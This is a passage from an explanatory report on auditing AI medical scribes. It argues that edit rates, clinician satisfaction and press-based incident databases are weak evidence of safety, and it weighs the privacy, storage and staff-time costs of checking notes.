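Automated checks are still worth using for content that is in the note. Fox and colleagues cite research by Chung and colleagues in which an AI checker with access to patients' records agreed with clinicians on 93% of the statements in hospital summaries. Physicians in the planted-error experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, so they don't seem to share the models' particular weakness with omissions. It might make sense for software to check each drug, dose and finding in the note while the clinician looks for what is missing. Nobody has tested whether this catches more errors than either alone.

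### Why edit rates and satisfaction are weak evidence of safety

The amount clinicians change each draft is a risky measure of safety, though services may want to use it because suppliers can easily report it. In the UC Davis pilot, physicians changed a median of 9% of the words, but individual averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Of the 960 notes with this data, 143 had no edits. Some of those notes may have been perfect, but physicians may not have read others.

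The amount of editing also did not rise with the number of errors that physicians found. Ear, nose and throat specialists reported no quality problems in the 26 drafts they assessed, but they changed a median of 34% of the words in their notes. Family physicians did report problems but changed about 8%. The samples were small, and the specialists may just have preferred a different style.

A word count also does not measure how much an edit matters. Correcting Mr Hale's insulin dose from 40 units to 30 changes one word in a 400-word note, or 0.25%.

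Changes in editing over time are more useful. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of notes that physicians edit heavily and the share they leave unedited, as possible early signs that their vigilance has changed. A sudden rise in edits after an update would be a good reason to audit some notes.

Satisfaction is an even weaker guide, as the survey after the planted-error experiment showed. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* describes an outpatient trial in which 47% of the staff who answered a survey reported hallucinations, including false allergies and measurements. Some clinicians still considered the inaccuracies acceptable. They may be right that the scribe saves more trouble than it causes, but patients bear much of the risk when an error gets through.

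Research on AI scribes has mostly measured what clinicians think of them. *AI scribes cut paperwork but hide dangerous errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a review in *The Lancet Digital Health* of 52 studies, only four of them randomised trials. The review found consistently high satisfaction, few formal accuracy audits, and almost no structured error tracking in real-world use. There is evidence for some parts of the tracking system described above, but no known trial of the whole system.

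### What public incident databases capture

Several organisations keep public lists of harm involving AI. The OECD's monitor, for example, groups news articles about an event into one entry. Its entry on Ontario's scribes, which has an AI-generated summary and classification, lists physical injury among the types of harm and refers to "realized harm or at least harm that has occurred indirectly". The auditor had reported no injured patient. A count of entries labelled as injuries would therefore include this one, even though the audit used test recordings.

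The entry also counts as one event, although it covers 20 products and a programme that about 5,000 doctors use. Databases built from press reports record what journalists can find and readers will care about, such as a critical audit, a lawsuit or a patient's striking story. The London man's false diabetes diagnosis became news because he traced it to an AI tool and a magazine reviewed his records. These databases will miss wrong doses that pharmacists correct over the phone, however often that happens.

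*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that many reports coded as algorithm malfunctions in the FDA's database of device problems actually described mistakes by technicians or analysts. The database does not track how human errors and AI devices interact, which investigators need to know when a doctor signs a faulty AI draft.

*The AI incident disclosure shadow* cites research from other safety-critical fields showing that the number of recorded incidents depends heavily on reporting incentives and whether people can report confidentially. A rise in reports after a hospital adds an AI category would therefore probably be a good sign. Public databases are most useful for learning what can go wrong. A safety officer could read the entries on AI scribes once a month and add any new kind of failure to the hazard log.

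### Storage, privacy and staff time

Storing the data is cheap. The drafts and signed versions of a million notes would take up roughly 10 gigabytes. A million ten-minute recordings, compressed for speech, would take up about 2.4 terabytes, which fits on a single hard drive. Secure storage and backups would cost more.

Privacy is a much bigger problem. A recording can include a patient's voice, a relative's illness and an account of abuse that the doctor deliberately left out of the note, so a leak of recordings would be far worse than a leak of drafts. The Joint Commission and CHAI advise organisations to apply the "minimum necessary" standard to patient information.

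To allow audits while limiting this risk, a service could delete recordings after four weeks, except for a random sample that it keeps until the audit is done. Mr Osei phoned after a week, so his recording would still exist, but if a patient fell two months after the visit, the recording would probably have been deleted. Patients should be able to refuse, but those who do are probably more likely to have talked about mental health or abuse, so the service would learn least from the audit about some of its most sensitive notes.

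Staff time is the most common objection to heavier checking. Auditing 300 notes a month at 15 minutes each would take 900 hours a year, or about three seconds for each of the service's million notes. If clinicians spent an extra minute checking every note, it would take about 16,700 hours. A practice with four doctors could not run the audit alone, but a region could run one for all its practices.

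That extra minute would use up a third to a half of the two to three minutes that scribes saved per consultation in the NHS evaluation. The American Bazaar's *The ambient AI scribe illusion* (2026) reports much smaller effects in the first randomised trials, with about 23 seconds saved per encounter in one and no measurable improvement in another. On those figures, the extra minute would exceed the time saved.

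A service can save some of this time by checking more closely where errors do the most damage. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend checking tools that inform clinical decisions more often than tools that help with documentation. That distinction is too simple for AI scribes, because a note recording a change to a patient's insulin is documentation but also guides the next nurse. Clinicians would do better to spend the extra minute on notes with a new diagnosis or a change of medicine, and less time on notes from routine visits where nothing changed. If tests with planted errors showed that reviewing the riskier notes safely takes longer than writing them, clinicians should go back to writing those notes themselves.
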